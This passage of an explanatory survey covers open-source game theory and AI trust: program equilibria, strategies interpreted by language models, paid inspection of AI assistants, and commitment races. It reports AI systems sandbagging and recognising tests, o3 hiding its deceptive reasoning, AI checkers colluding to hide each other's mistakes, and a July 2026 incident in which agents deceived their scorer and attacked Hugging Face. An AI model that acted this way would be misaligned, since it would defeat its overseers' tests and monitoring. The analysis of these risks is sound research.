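where (Ax)ᵢ is the type's own average payoff and xᵀAx is the population's. In the Coin Game, the purely score-maximising type took over from every starting point. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a population of cooperative agents was stable, and so was a population of deceptive ones.

The researchers call such stable points approximate program equilibria. This is much weaker than Tennenholtz's definition, which requires that no other program would do better. The population contains three sets of instructions, and a stable point shows only that none of the three can invade. A fourth set, or a better program written under one of the three, might still be able to invade.

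A better program may not be hard to find. Two programs that play plain tit for tat for ten rounds earn 30 points each. If one defects in the last round, it earns 32, because no round is left for retaliation. To prevent this, the other program would have to read its opponent's code and notice the planned defection, but the models had largely stopped writing such checks. The researchers didn't formally verify any of the programs, and they say it remains open whether code written by language models can meet machine-checkable safety proofs.

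For the same reason, the outcome could change with later models. A stronger model should be better at reading code accurately, but also at finding a profitable last-round defection. CoopEval, a 2026 benchmark, found that stronger reasoners defect more readily in one-shot games when they can't read each other's strategies. Repeating the 2025 experiments would be cheap, since all of them together cost less than $50.

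### Improving a program against a known opponent

*Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, from December 2025, turns program writing into a learning algorithm. An agent can't sensibly take the millions of parameters in another agent's neural network as input, and very different parameters can produce the same behaviour. The paper therefore represents each agent's policy as source code and uses a language model as an approximate interpreter.

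The algorithm, Programmatic Iterated Best Response, works on one agent at a time:

1. Hold the other agents' programs fixed and show their code to the language model.
2. Have the model write a program that does as well as possible against them.
3. Run the program, and collect its payoffs and the results of tests for coding errors.
4. Turn these results into written suggestions, have the model revise the program, and repeat.
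5. Move on to the next agent, which now faces the revised program.

The paper calls the suggestions in step 4 textual gradients, by analogy with gradient ascent on a network's parameters. It reports that the method "effectively solves" several standard coordination games and Level-Based Foraging, a cooperative task on a grid.

These tasks reward cooperation, so they test whether a model can adapt its program to a partner's. They are a much weaker test of whether it can protect itself from an opponent that gains by cheating. If the process converges, the language model has found no better program, but one may still exist. The paper credits Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner as the first to use language models as approximate interpreters in program games.

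### Strategies in ordinary language

If a language model is going to interpret the opponent's code, players could submit descriptions of their strategies instead. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026) uses short texts as strategies. One player, the dictator, has 60 units of some resource and either shares them equally with the other player or takes them all. A language model reads both players' texts and decides whether the dictator's strategy implies sharing with this recipient or taking everything. Every pair plays twice, so that each player is the dictator once, and each strategy also plays against a copy of itself.

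An amount v is worth ln(1 + v) to whoever receives it, so each extra unit adds less value than the one before. Sharing lowers the dictator's value by about 0.68 and raises the recipient's by 3.43, roughly five times as much. If value were proportional to the amount, players would gain nothing from cooperating, because two who shared would do no better than two who took everything.

Glass's main tournament had nine strategies, which came to about 500 words altogether. Claude Opus 4.6 made the 81 decisions:

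| Strategy | Rule | Shares with | Receives from | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mirror | Share if the recipient would share with me | 8 | 8 | 59.055 |
| Cooperation coalition | Take from the selfish and from the "overly generous" | 3 | 7 | 59.005 |
| Chivalry | Treat others as they would treat someone who always shares | 5 | 7 | 57.651 |
| Conditional cooperator | Share with those who follow norms of reciprocity | 7 | 7 | 56.298 |
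| Anti-exploiter | Share with strategies that seem kind or cooperative | 8 | 7 | 55.621 |
| Universalizability | Share if copies of the recipient would share with each other | 8 | 7 | 55.621 |
| Intelligence | Share if the recipient's choice depends on the other player in a non-trivial way | 7 | 6 | 52.864 |
| Generous | Always share | 9 | 5 | 48.076 |
| Selfish | Always take | 0 | 1 | 40.432 |

The two strategies that ignore the other player finished last. But if everyone submitted Selfish, nobody would gain by switching, so mutual taking is an equilibrium here too.

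Cooperation coalition and Chivalry are both meant to support cooperation, but they take from each other. The coalition punishes Generous for sharing with Selfish, and Chivalry punishes anyone who would take from Generous, including the coalition. In Glass's population model, when selection was strong, about 80% of random starting points led to a mix containing the coalition but almost no Generous players. The rest led to a mix in which Chivalry and Generous both survived.

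### When the wording leaves room

When Mirror plays its own copy, mutual sharing and mutual taking both fit the rule, as with any two players who copy each other. The language model chose sharing. When this question came up in one match, it reasoned that Mirror is "cooperative in nature" and that reciprocal strategies end up cooperating. Glass defends this as a fair reading of what Mirror's author meant, but acknowledges that the cooperative result depends on the interpreter as well as the text. If the model had changed only Mirror's match with its copy to mutual taking, Mirror would have scored 56.298 and dropped from first place to a tie for third.

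Glass had two other models repeat the 81 decisions to see how much they depended on the interpreter. GPT-5.6 Sol made the same decision as Claude Opus 4.6 in 79 cases, and Claude Fable 5 did so in 78. Fable 5's safety filter misclassified Chivalry's text as a cybersecurity risk and blocked eight decisions, which an older Claude model made instead. Glass concludes that the decisions depend little on which model makes them.

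The ranking is more fragile than it appears from these numbers. The models disagreed on five decisions, two of which concerned whether the coalition should take from Anti-exploiter and Universalizability for being "overly generous". Neither shares with Selfish, so it would have been reasonable to read the phrase more narrowly and exclude them. Under that reading, both would have risen from joint fifth to a three-way tie with Mirror for first, and the coalition would have fallen to 57.651, level with Chivalry. Models trained on much the same text may also share habits of interpretation, so their agreement doesn't prove that they are right.

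Entrants could try to exploit those habits. *The Open Strategy Dictator Game*, an earlier call for entries that used Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the interpreter, drew the objection that the contest would turn into adversarial prompt-writing. The best strategy might be a text that makes any model reading it decide in the author's favour, whatever the other strategy requires. The reply was that a person reviews the entries and rejects clear attempts to do this. Such screening works for nine short texts by known entrants, but because of it the tournament didn't test how well the interpreter resists manipulation. In a program game, an opponent's text can fool a program that analyses it badly, as several entries showed in 2013, but it can't change what the program's instructions mean.

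## Whether people can trust an AI system by inspecting it

In the games so far, each side could usually learn something about the other before acting. People who decide whether to rely on an AI system are in a different position, because they can inspect it but it cannot read them. The argument for using open-source game theory here has four steps:

1. People can inspect an AI system, by reading its code or by running copies of it.
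2. Inspection reveals what the system will do.
3. People can make their own conduct depend on what they find.
4. The system, or the company that builds it, therefore does better by being trustworthy.

Conitzer and Oesterheld support much of this argument. Critch and colleagues value programs like DUPOC because these programs reward opponents whose cooperation is easy to verify. Both groups present these ideas as reasons for further research, and each step of the argument can fail.

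### Paying to look inside

In *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players*, Vojtěch Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer study a case in which inspection works perfectly but costs money. Alice has $100,000 in savings and could let an AI assistant from a company called Bobble manage them. If the assistant is honest, it makes a profit of $50,000, which Alice and Bobble split. But Bobble may have instructed it to fake a malfunction and take the whole $150,000. In thousands of dollars, with Alice's payoff first, the game is:

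| | Bobble's AI cooperates | Bobble's AI defects |
|---|---|---|
| Alice trusts | 25, 25 | −100, 150 |
| Alice walks out | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

If Alice cannot inspect the assistant, Bobble gains by defecting whenever she trusts it. She therefore walks out, and both get nothing.

Now suppose Bobble shares some of the code, and Alice can pay a programmer $7,000 to run the assistant in isolation and find out exactly what it will do. The assistant cannot react to this check. There is no equilibrium in which Alice always checks and Bobble always cooperates, because if Bobble always cooperated, Alice could save $7,000 by not checking. If she never checked, Bobble would defect.

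In the equilibrium that involves trust, both sides randomise. Let d be the probability that Bobble defects. Alice gets 25(1 − d) − 100d on average if she trusts blindly. If she simulates, she walks out when she finds a defection, so she gets 25(1 − d) − 7 on average. The two are equal when d is 7%. Let t be the probability that Alice trusts blindly. Bobble gets 25 by cooperating and 150t on average by defecting, and these are equal when t is 1/6. Alice therefore simulates five times in six. About 1.2% of the time, Alice trusts blindly and Bobble defects, so she loses her savings.

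The same calculation works for other prices:

| Cost of simulating | Bobble defects | Alice simulates | Alice's average | Bobble's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 1% | 5/6 | $23,750 | $25,000 |
| $7,000 | 7% | 5/6 | $16,250 | $25,000 |
| $15,000 | 15% | 5/6 | $6,250 | $25,000 |

When checking is cheaper, Bobble is more honest, and Alice gets all of the benefit. She doesn't check more often, because her rate of checking only has to make Bobble indifferent between cooperating and defecting, and that depends on Bobble's payoffs. Her gain disappears when checking costs $20,000.

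The bad equilibrium also remains. If inspection costs $7,000 and Bobble defects at least 72% of the time, Alice does best to walk out without inspecting. Inspection therefore makes trust possible but doesn't guarantee it. Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer prove a similar result for a class of games in which the only obstacle to cooperation is a lack of trust in the player being simulated. Except when certain payoffs are tied, these games all have an equilibrium that makes both players better off if the price of simulation is low enough.

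### When the system can randomise

Alice's programmer could predict the assistant's exact action even if the assistant chose it at random. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues, 2024) assumes instead that simulation reveals only the probability of each action. In this version, Bob sends a robot to do business with Alice. If she trusts the robot and it cooperates, she and Bob each get 20. If she trusts it and it defects, she loses 100 and Bob gains 100. Simulating the robot costs her 2.

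Bob could send a robot that always cooperates, but he does better with one that cooperates 99% of the time, since Alice would still trust it after seeing its probabilities. He can lower the probability of cooperation to 5/6, where trusting the robot gives her exactly 0 on average. But then she can never make up the 2 that simulating the robot would take off her payoff, so she walks out, just as she would if simulation were impossible.

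Simulation becomes useful again if Alice can trust the robot partially and the robot cannot tell how far she trusts it. Suppose partial trust gives Alice and Bob 10 each if the robot cooperates, and moves 25 from Alice to Bob if it defects. Alice prefers full trust only if the robot cooperates at least 88.2% of the time. Bob wants full trust, so he has a reason to meet this threshold. In the resulting equilibrium, he sends a robot that meets it 92% of the time and one that always defects 8% of the time. Alice simulates the robot about 31% of the time and otherwise trusts it partially without simulating it. Her average payoff is 3.4 and Bob's is 17.2. Inspection can therefore be more useful to people who can give a system a limited job first than to those who must choose between full trust and none.

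### When inspection does harm

Being able to simulate another player can leave the simulator worse off, even if it is free and optional. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* shows this with the following game, in which the inspector's payoff comes first:

| | System plays L | System plays R |
|---|---|---|
| Inspector plays U | 0, 3 | 1, 2 |
| Inspector plays D | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

The system does better with L whatever the inspector does, so without simulation the inspector plays D and gets 2, while the system gets 1. If the inspector simulates the system first, the system can gain by committing to R, because the inspector will see this and do best by playing U. The system then gets 2 and the inspector only 1. The original equilibrium still exists when simulation is free, but it no longer survives small mistakes by the players.

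Simulation can also hurt both sides by destroying privacy. In another example from the same paper, two people can start a business that earns each of them 100. The second partner keeps the profits in an account with a four-letter password. With 456,976 possible passwords and jail for a wrong guess, the first partner has no reason to try. But if the first partner could simulate the second cheaply, they would learn the password and steal the money. Expecting this, the second partner would refuse to start the business. An AI agent that holds its owner's passwords or knows the highest price its owner will pay has a similar reason to avoid inspection.

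### The system cannot read the person

Simulating the other player doesn't help in the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma if only one side can do it. A person who learns that an AI system will cooperate still gains by defecting, and the system cannot predict the defection. It therefore has no reason to cooperate. FairBot and DUPOC can cooperate safely because each can prove that the other will cooperate.

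One-sided inspection is most useful when, as in Alice's case, the only thing missing is people's trust in the system. It doesn't help when the system also has to trust people. For example, a developer might promise not to delete a system that reports its own faults. The developer can test copies of the system to see if they do this, but the system has no way to test whether the developer will keep the promise.

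Levine points out that people use contracts, treaties and audits to make their commitments credible. These could help with AI systems too, but a contract protects only a party that can get it enforced, and an AI system usually depends on people to enforce it.

People could also act through programs that the AI system can read. *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* relies on this, because each player has to delegate their action to an AI agent. But the person then has to trust that agent. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) proves that full trust requires a strong condition, even when the agent shares the person's goals and differs only in its beliefs. The person should be willing to delegate every possible decision only if, whenever they learned that the agent expects some quantity to be at least a certain size, they would expect this too. If someone learns that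 the agent expects a project to earn at least $1 million, but still expects it to earn only $800,000, there is some decision they should keep for themselves. The paper also develops weaker conditions for particular contexts, so a good record on one task may justify delegating that task without justifying broader delegation.

### Is the code on display the code that runs?

In a program game, a referee runs the code that the players have read. But Alice receives the assistant's code from the company that might rob her. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* acknowledges that the other party could supply fake code or change the real code after sharing it.

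*AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) gives an example that involved no fake code. HP printers accepted other companies' ink cartridges during testing, but rejected them after a later software update. HP had programmed the change to take effect several months after the update, which made it harder to detect. Inspecting the original software would not have revealed the change.

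Comparing two files can show that they are identical, but the inspector still has to know which file the computer is running. Inspectors can check this themselves if they run the system on their own machines, but people who use it over the internet have to rely on the company that operates it or on an auditor with access to the company's machines. The company or auditor has to repeat the check after each update.

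Conitzer and Oesterheld discuss a more gradual approach based on disarmament, in which the players take turns giving up some of their options. Each player verifies the other's last step before taking its own. They suggest that AI systems could do this by committing to lines of code in turn. Small steps limit how much either side loses if the other cheats once, but someone still has to verify that the committed lines are in force.

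### What people can read in a neural network

Even when an AI system's code is genuine, reading it may not reveal much about how the system will behave. FairBot's rule takes only a few lines of code, but the code of a large language model mostly describes how to combine billions of weights. Someone can understand every line and still not know whether the model will cooperate.

Levine writes that even the engineers who design current systems can often understand a system's reasoning only through its chain of thought, the text it writes while working on a problem. Researchers investigating the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face relied on such text. Levine adds that newer models can increasingly reason without writing anything down. The text can also mislead. Kovařík and colleagues report that when OpenAI penalised its model o3 for showing deceptive reasoning, the model learned to hide the signs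 of deception but kept behaving deceptively.

Results about small programs may not apply to neural networks, mainly because it may be impossible to prove anything about a large network's output. Cooper and colleagues made this point in favour of simulation. UK AISI says there is still a lot of uncertainty about how neural networks work, but it recommends the open problems posed by Critch and colleagues because these might help show how readable agents need to be to one another or to a person.

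Critch and colleagues expect their theorems to carry over to any sufficiently general reasoner, whether or not it uses formal proofs. This is a reasonable answer to the objection that neural networks don't search for proofs. But the theorems concern how capable agents might treat each other once they can inspect each other, and they don't give a person a way to inspect either agent.

Interpretability research, the study of what a model's internal activity means, currently provides evidence about models but no guarantees. UK AISI notes that most of this work is empirical, so conclusions about future models have to be extrapolated from past ones. Kovařík and colleagues group interpretability with testing because both draw conclusions from examples of a model's behaviour. Levine says activation steering, which changes a model's internal signals as it runs, is often brittle and unreliable.

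Formal verification provides guarantees, but only for the exact statement proved about the exact program. For example, the Lean proofs by Duclaux and colleagues establish what certain short programs do. Levine warns that a tool may correctly prove a weaker statement than its user intended. Before they can prove a claim such as "this system has no harmful goals", researchers still need precise definitions of an AI system's goals and beliefs.

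A simple program that limits what a model can do is much easier to verify than the model itself. If a payment agent can move money only through a short program that rejects transfers above $500, people can check that program without understanding the model. The program limits the loss from any one transfer to $500, but it doesn't make the model trustworthy.

### Systems that recognise tests

People who can't interpret a model can still run copies of it and observe how the copies behave. Kovařík and colleagues imagine a company that plans to test a coding assistant 1,000 times and then use it for 10,000 real tasks. The company thinks there is a 50% chance that the assistant is misaligned, meaning that its goal is to produce insecure code in real use. It will deploy the assistant only if the code from every test is secure.

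If a misaligned assistant produced insecure code at random on 1% of tasks, it would have about a 1 in 23,000 chance of passing all 1,000 tests, so passing would be strong evidence that the assistant is safe. But if the assistant can recognise tests, it can behave well on all of them and write insecure code on all 10,000 real tasks, so passing would provide no evidence that it is safe.

In an intermediate case, the assistant chooses its behaviour strategically but cannot tell tests from real tasks. Suppose it writes insecure code with probability p on each task, and chooses p to maximise the expected number of real tasks on which it does so. That number is 10,000p(1 − p)^1000, which is highest when p is 1/1001, or about 0.1%.

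| A misaligned assistant | Chance it passes | Chance an assistant that passes is misaligned | Average number of insecure results if deployed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defects at random on 1% of tasks | 0.004% | 0.004% | 100 |
| Acts strategically but cannot recognise tests | 37% | 27% | 10 |
| Recognises tests | 100% | 50% | 10,000 |

In the intermediate case, the tests are poor at identifying a misaligned assistant but very effective at restraining it. Whether ten insecure results are acceptable depends on how much damage one could do.

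In game theory, an AI system that cannot tell whether it has already been tested has imperfect recall. In *Imperfect Recall and AI Delegation*, Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen (2024) study a person who cannot punish a possibly misaligned AI system or restrict its options, but can test it without revealing which tasks are real. They find that committing to a plan of tests can help the person screen out a misaligned system and discipline it.

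It may become harder to hide from an AI system whether it is being tested. In one test that Kovařík and colleagues describe, the model Claude 3.7 noted that a high biology score would prevent its deployment and planned to give some wrong answers. It then guessed that the test was of its ethics and answered correctly. Because it behaved well partly because it thought it was being tested, the result is weak evidence of what it would do otherwise. In 2025 the researchers thought current systems' scores on benchmarks of this awareness were not particularly impressive, but expected them to improve.

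A system can also exploit tests without reasoning about them. In an experiment with digital organisms, researchers removed those that reproduced too quickly during certain test periods. The organisms evolved to reproduce slowly during the tests and quickly the rest of the time. Makers of antivirus software face a similar problem with viruses designed to avoid decoy computers, and respond by making the decoys more realistic. By the theorem on undetectable deviations, testing cannot support any new pure equilibrium outcome if a system can always change its real behaviour without changing its test results.

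Even a system that can't recognise tests has to estimate how likely it is to be in one. Conitzer and Oesterheld consider an AI agent that has just received $30 because somebody gave up $10, and can now return $15 or keep everything. If the giver may be simulating the agent to decide whether to send the money, the agent has a reason to return some. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the giver simulates the agent once before the real interaction, and otherwise there is no simulation. Some philosophers say the agent should still believe that the probability of no simulation is 1/2. Others say it is 1/3, because the agent faces the decision twice if there is a simulation and once if there isn't. According to Conitzer and Oesterheld, the first answer generally leads to good decisions with evidential decision theory, and the second with causal decision theory. A tester therefore needs to know something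 about how the system reasons, as well as whether it can recognise the test.

### Acting on what inspection finds

Inspection protects Alice only because she can refuse to use Bobble's assistant. Levine describes how competition may take this option away. A trading program may outperform human traders even though nobody can explain why it is profitable, and firms that refuse to use such programs lose business to those that do. If refusing cost Alice more than $100,000, she would do better to trust the assistant even when she knew it would steal her savings, so Bobble would have no reason to make it honest.

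People may still be able to use an AI system without first establishing that it is trustworthy, if they can show that it couldn't do harm under given safeguards. UK AISI recommends work on control evaluations, which test this by having one team try to make a possibly misaligned system cause harm while another tries to prevent it.

Even if people can and do act on what they learn from inspecting a system, someone has to respond to the incentive to make the system honest. In Alice's case, that is Bobble, which chooses the assistant's instructions. The result therefore gives companies a reason to build honest systems, but it doesn't show that they know how. If training gives a system goals its developers didn't intend, the system itself has to find honesty worthwhile.

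Whether people can trust an AI system by inspecting it depends on how much it could gain by betraying them. Bobble can get six times as much by defecting as by cooperating, so Alice has to check at least 5/6 of the time to deter it. If defecting were worth 100 times as much as cooperating, she would have to check at least 99% of the time. A system that could gain enormously from one betrayal would need almost constant inspection, and the inspection would have to be very hard to fool.

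Developers also cannot assume that a system will learn to be trustworthy because it would benefit from being so. Conitzer and Oesterheld report that standard learning algorithms tend to learn mutual defection in program games, even though cooperation is also an equilibrium. Training can also reward a system for merely appearing to do what people want. In an example from Kovařík and colleagues, people judged a simulated robot hand on how well it grasped an object, and it learned to look as if it was grasping the object without doing so. The incentive to pass inspection makes systems trustworthy only to the extent that the inspection is accurate.

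### A cooperative affidavit

Critch and colleagues suggest that human institutions might use some of the same ideas with each other. They propose a "cooperative affidavit", a signed document for two institutions that already have rules like DUPOC's. Representatives first examine the other institution's policies, culture and staff, and attach their findings. The document then argues as follows:

1. The document and its attached records are a self-fulfilling prediction that both institutions will cooperate.
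2. Members of both institutions can understand them, and can therefore tell that the other will cooperate.
3. Each institution's policies and culture make it cooperate once it concludes that the other will.
4. Both institutions will therefore cooperate.

The argument is circular, but the bounded version of Löb's theorem shows that some circular arguments of this kind are valid for programs. The affidavit only prompts the institutions to follow rules they already have; it isn't a contract and imposes no penalties. Most of the effort therefore goes into adopting those rules and documenting them convincingly. The affidavit is more an analogy to Löb's theorem than an application of it, because its form is based on a self-referring proof of the theorem that Critch and colleagues hope somebody will find.

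Organisations would find the conditions hard to meet. DUPOC's code determines what DUPOC does, but people carry out an organisation's rules and can reinterpret or replace them. If two companies each have a rule to share their research data once they know the other will, a new director could still cancel the plan after the affidavit is signed. If the companies face a Prisoner's Dilemma, each gains by defecting even when it is sure the other will share. Only a company's own rule stops it from defecting, so the easier that rule is to change, the less reliable the affidavit is.

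Critch and colleagues don't require complete certainty. They think their result for programs that randomise suggests that institutions with imperfect knowledge of each other might also cooperate in this way. They also cite research on self-fulfilling prophecies in fields from education to finance, including studies of how teachers' expectations affect their students. This research supports the idea that predictions can change behaviour, but doesn't show that a signed prediction can produce cooperation between organisations with reasons to defect. Even in finance the evidence is disputed. Critch and colleagues quote the economist Paul Krugman, who thinks it is very difficult to tell currency crises caused by people's fears from those that were coming anyway.

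An individual is even less likely to meet the conditions, since nobody else can inspect a person's decision rule. The affidavit seems most plausible for organisations that let software take the final step. The two companies could give programs control of their data, with each side's data released only if the other's is released too. They would then have to trust the programs and verify that the programs they had inspected were the ones controlling the data.

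## Collusion, threats and commitment races

Programs that let two companies share research data safely could also let them fix prices. A conditional commitment can help the parties that make it, but the theorems about DUPOC and similar programs don't cover its effects on anyone else. When the commitment is a threat, it may help only one of the parties.

### When people want to prevent cooperation

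Suppose a company has two AI systems check each other's work. Each has made a mistake, the other has found it, and each can either report what it found or keep quiet. A system that reports gains 1, and a system whose mistake comes to light loses 3. Duclaux and colleagues point out that when each system is tempted to report, the two are in a Prisoner's Dilemma, and collusion is mutual cooperation. Here cooperating means keeping quiet. If each hidden mistake costs the public 10, the usual payoffs give this table:

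| | System A | System B | Cost to the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both keep quiet | 2 | 2 | 20 |
| Only A reports | 3 | −1 | 10 |
| Only B reports | −1 | 3 | 10 |
| Both report | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The company wants mutual defection, which it gets in the ordinary game because reporting dominates. But if the systems can read each other's code and both work like DUPOC, each proves that the other will keep quiet, so neither reports. Systems with different code can collude this way too.

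A bigger reward for catching the other system doesn't break up the collusion. Suppose the company raises a lone reporter's payoff from 3 to 300. No program can get this payoff against DUPOC, because DUPOC keeps quiet only if its opponent does. A system that switches to reporting still gets 0, so two DUPOCs are still in equilibrium. The company has to give each system more than 2 when both report. That could work, but it also gives the systems a reason to invent mistakes.

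The company could also limit what the systems can find out about each other. Duclaux and colleagues think designers of such checks should control how transparent the systems are to each other, since more transparency led to more cooperation in their experiments. This is a sensible precaution, although two copies of the same model may be able to predict each other without reading any code.

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) covers problems that arise among several AI systems, whereas most surveys of AI risk concentrate on single systems. It treats collusion as a separate category, alongside miscoordination and conflict. One of its case studies is algorithmic collusion in the German retail petrol market, where pricing software that keeps prices high at rival stations benefits the stations at drivers' expense. Because the stations can see each other's prices every day, repeated play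 could sustain this collusion even if no program read another's code.

### The July 2026 incident

In July 2026, OpenAI ran many AI agents on a test of hacking ability. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another, but according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 of them communicated through an improvised message board, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In about five days they assigned one another jobs and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, including requests for help, ideas, results, software tools and login credentials. Much of this work aimed to deceive the software that would score them, so it was collusion in the sense used here.

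It was not evidence of program equilibrium, because the agents read each other's messages, and a message doesn't determine what its sender will do. One agent promised to run an experiment that would probably ruin its own chances on the test, then tried to put it off for two hours. Another agent pressed it to keep its promise, and the first apparently decided to go ahead. If the promise had been part of a submitted program, the program would have carried it out without any persuasion.

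For most of this period, anyone could post under any name, so agents could not be sure who had written a message. After a case of mistaken identity, some of them began signing messages cryptographically to show who sent them, though a signature can't show that the sender will do what the message promises.

Program equilibrium also requires conditional behaviour, so that a player who stops cooperating does worse. METR found that the agents mostly gave help freely and rarely made explicit trades. They may not even have faced a Prisoner's Dilemma, because many of them had the same aim and a general way to deceive the scorer would have helped them all. Some of those that took risks for the group had little to lose, because they had little time left or thought they had already failed.

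A simpler explanation is that the agents were very alike. About 95% of those in the attack were instances of one model, which OpenAI described as a research model not intended for production. One researcher told the investigators that the agents' training had included collaborating with other agents in certain cases. METR's investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose, so this explanation is also unconfirmed. The investigators had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that they considered often unreliable.

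### Threats and the race to commit

Suppose B can spend 1 to do 5 worth of damage to A, and demands 3 for leaving A alone. If A refuses, B gains nothing by carrying out the threat and loses 1, so A has good reason to doubt that B would do it. But B could submit a program that attacks unless A's program pays. If A's program reads B's program and pays, A loses 3 instead of 5.

A's best protection is a program that never pays, because B then has nothing to gain from a threat. But if A submits that program and B submits one that attacks unless A pays, B's program attacks, and A loses 5 and B loses 1. Each side would have liked the other to know about its commitment before choosing a program.

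The game of Chicken shows the same problem more simply. Two drivers head towards each other, and each can swerve or drive on. Clifton (2020), in *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, uses these payoffs:

| | B swerves | B drives on |
|---|---|---|
| A swerves | 0, 0 | −1, 1 |
| A drives on | 1, −1 | −10, −10 |

If A knows that B will drive on, A does better to swerve and lose 1 than to crash and lose 10. A driver who visibly throws the steering wheel out of the window therefore wins, provided the other driver can still swerve. Suppose A expects B to do this first if A waits, which would leave A with −1. If A throws the wheel out now, A gets 1, unless B does so at the same time, in which case both get −10. If the chance of this is x, throwing the wheel out now gives A 1 − 11x on average, which is better than −1 if x is below 2/11, or about 18%. If both drivers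 reason this way and each puts the chance at 10%, both will throw out their steering wheels and crash.

Clifton calls this rush to commit first a commitment race, a term from Daniel Kokotajlo, and worries that AI systems or the people in charge of them might rush to commit themselves to threats. Transparency could make the race better or worse. A country that watches its rival closely may discover a doomsday device before the rival finishes it. But transparency also gives drivers in a game of chicken more reason to throw out the steering wheel, because the other driver can see them do it.

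### Commitments that depend on other commitments

One reply is that a program can commit to a rule instead of an action. The rule can take the other side's commitment into account no matter when the other side made it, so the program doesn't need to commit first.

DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, show how this can still go wrong. Two people have AI assistants arrange a meeting, which takes place only if both assistants choose the same time slot:

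| Choice of slots | Player 1 | Player 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Both choose slot 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Both choose slot 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Both choose slot 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Different slots | 0 | 0 |

A firm program always chooses its owner's favourite slot. A flexible program chooses the other owner's favourite if it reads a firm program, and otherwise chooses its own owner's favourite. Against a flexible opponent, a firm program gets 3, while a flexible one gets 0 because each program chooses its own owner's favourite. Against a firm opponent, a firm program gets 0 and a flexible one gets 1. If these are the only options, a player should submit the firm program when the chance of a flexible opponent is above 1/4. If both players think the chance is that high, both submit firm programs and the meeting never happens. Reading code doesn't prevent this, because the players submit their programs before either program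 reads the other.

The problem remains when both designers want only a fair deal but have different ideas of what is fair. Suppose two firms save $100,000 by working together. One firm's program accepts only a division in proportion to money invested, which gives that firm $70,000. The other firm's program accepts only a division in proportion to hours worked, which gives the other firm $70,000. Both programs refuse anything less so that nobody can profit by making them an unfair offer. They can read each other's code and see why they disagree, but they still don't reach a deal.

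A more tolerant program would avoid some of these failures, but it would also give other designers a reason to demand more. Oesterheld told Filan that the outcome should still be good if a player cooperates in slightly the wrong way. He added that it is less clear which departures should count as harmless, and that this probably depends a lot on the game.

### Making a conflict less harmful

A safe Pareto improvement, an idea from Oesterheld and Conitzer, is a change to the instructions people give to delegates, such as AI systems, that act for them. Whatever the delegates would have done under the old instructions, the change leaves nobody worse off, and it leaves somebody better off in at least some cases. People can make this change without deciding what is fair or knowing how likely the delegates are to reach a deal.

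DiGiovanni and colleagues give the example of two parties that would go to war over a territory. They tell their delegates to settle the matter by a lottery that gives each side the same chance of getting the territory as a war would. Clifton sets out a similar example, due to Robert Powell, in which the chances come from a war simulator that both sides trust. Suppose the territory is worth 10, A would win a war with probability 60%, and war costs each side 7:

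| | B yields | B fights |
|---|---|---|
| A yields | 0, 0 | 0, 10 |
| A fights | 10, 0 | −1, −3 |

Under the new instructions, if both delegates decide to fight, they hold the lottery instead. A then gets 6 on average and B gets 4. The other three outcomes stay the same, so neither side can lose by the change.

This works only if the delegates decide whether to fight as though there would be a real war. If they took the lottery into account, choosing to fight would carry no risk, and B's delegate would never yield. The change would then be unsafe for A, which would get only 60% of the territory's value on average when it might have got all of it from an opponent that feared war.

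Both governments must also agree on the odds, and the loser must accept the lottery's result. Each must be confident that the other's delegate has the new instructions, because a delegate that lost the lottery and then went to war would leave the other side worse off than before. These conditions are easier to meet if the delegates are programs that both sides can inspect.

A Pareto improvement for the players can be bad for everyone else. Two petrol companies in a price war would both gain by instructing their pricing programs to replace the war with something less costly to the companies. Drivers would then lose the low prices.

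Later work on safe Pareto improvements includes *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (2025), on how to infer them without first choosing an equilibrium, and *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (2026), on how widely they apply.

### Programs that renegotiate

Oesterheld and Conitzer's players assign no probabilities to what their delegates will do. DiGiovanni and colleagues consider players who do have such beliefs and who submit programs that read each other. Each program has a default, which is what the player would otherwise have submitted, and a rule that replaces wasteful outcomes with better ones. It works like this:

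1. If the opponent isn't a renegotiating program, follow the default.
2. Otherwise, work out what the two defaults would do against each other.
3. If that outcome is wasteful and both programs' rules replace it with the same better outcome, play that.
4. If not, do what the default would have done against the other default.

In the meeting game, if both players follow firm defaults, they choose different slots and each gets 0. If both players' rules replace this outcome with slot 3, each gets 1.

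A player seems to risk nothing by renegotiating, because if the programs don't agree on an improvement, the player gets the same as before, and if they do, nobody is worse off. DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that, on average, players never lose by renegotiating if they are certain that other programs won't punish it. This means that a program that doesn't end up renegotiating with a player's program treats that program exactly as it would treat the player's default program.

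That assumption is reasonable for programs, since it is hard to see why one would punish an offer that can't leave it worse off. It is less reassuring when designers know in advance that their opponent will renegotiate. In the meeting game, a firm program now gets 3 against a flexible opponent and 1 against a firm one, while a flexible program gets 1 against either, so being firm no longer carries any risk. A player 2 who would have given way may therefore submit a firm program, leaving player 1 with 1 instead of 3. The theorem doesn't cover this, because it takes each player's beliefs about the other's program as fixed.

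The players also have to choose the same improvement, which may lead to another dispute. DiGiovanni and colleagues solve part of this problem by having each program list every improvement it would accept. If the lists overlap, a common rule picks an efficient outcome from the overlap. The list can depend on the opponent's program, so a player can accept a modest outcome to reach a deal with a stubborn opponent without risking the same outcome against a generous one.

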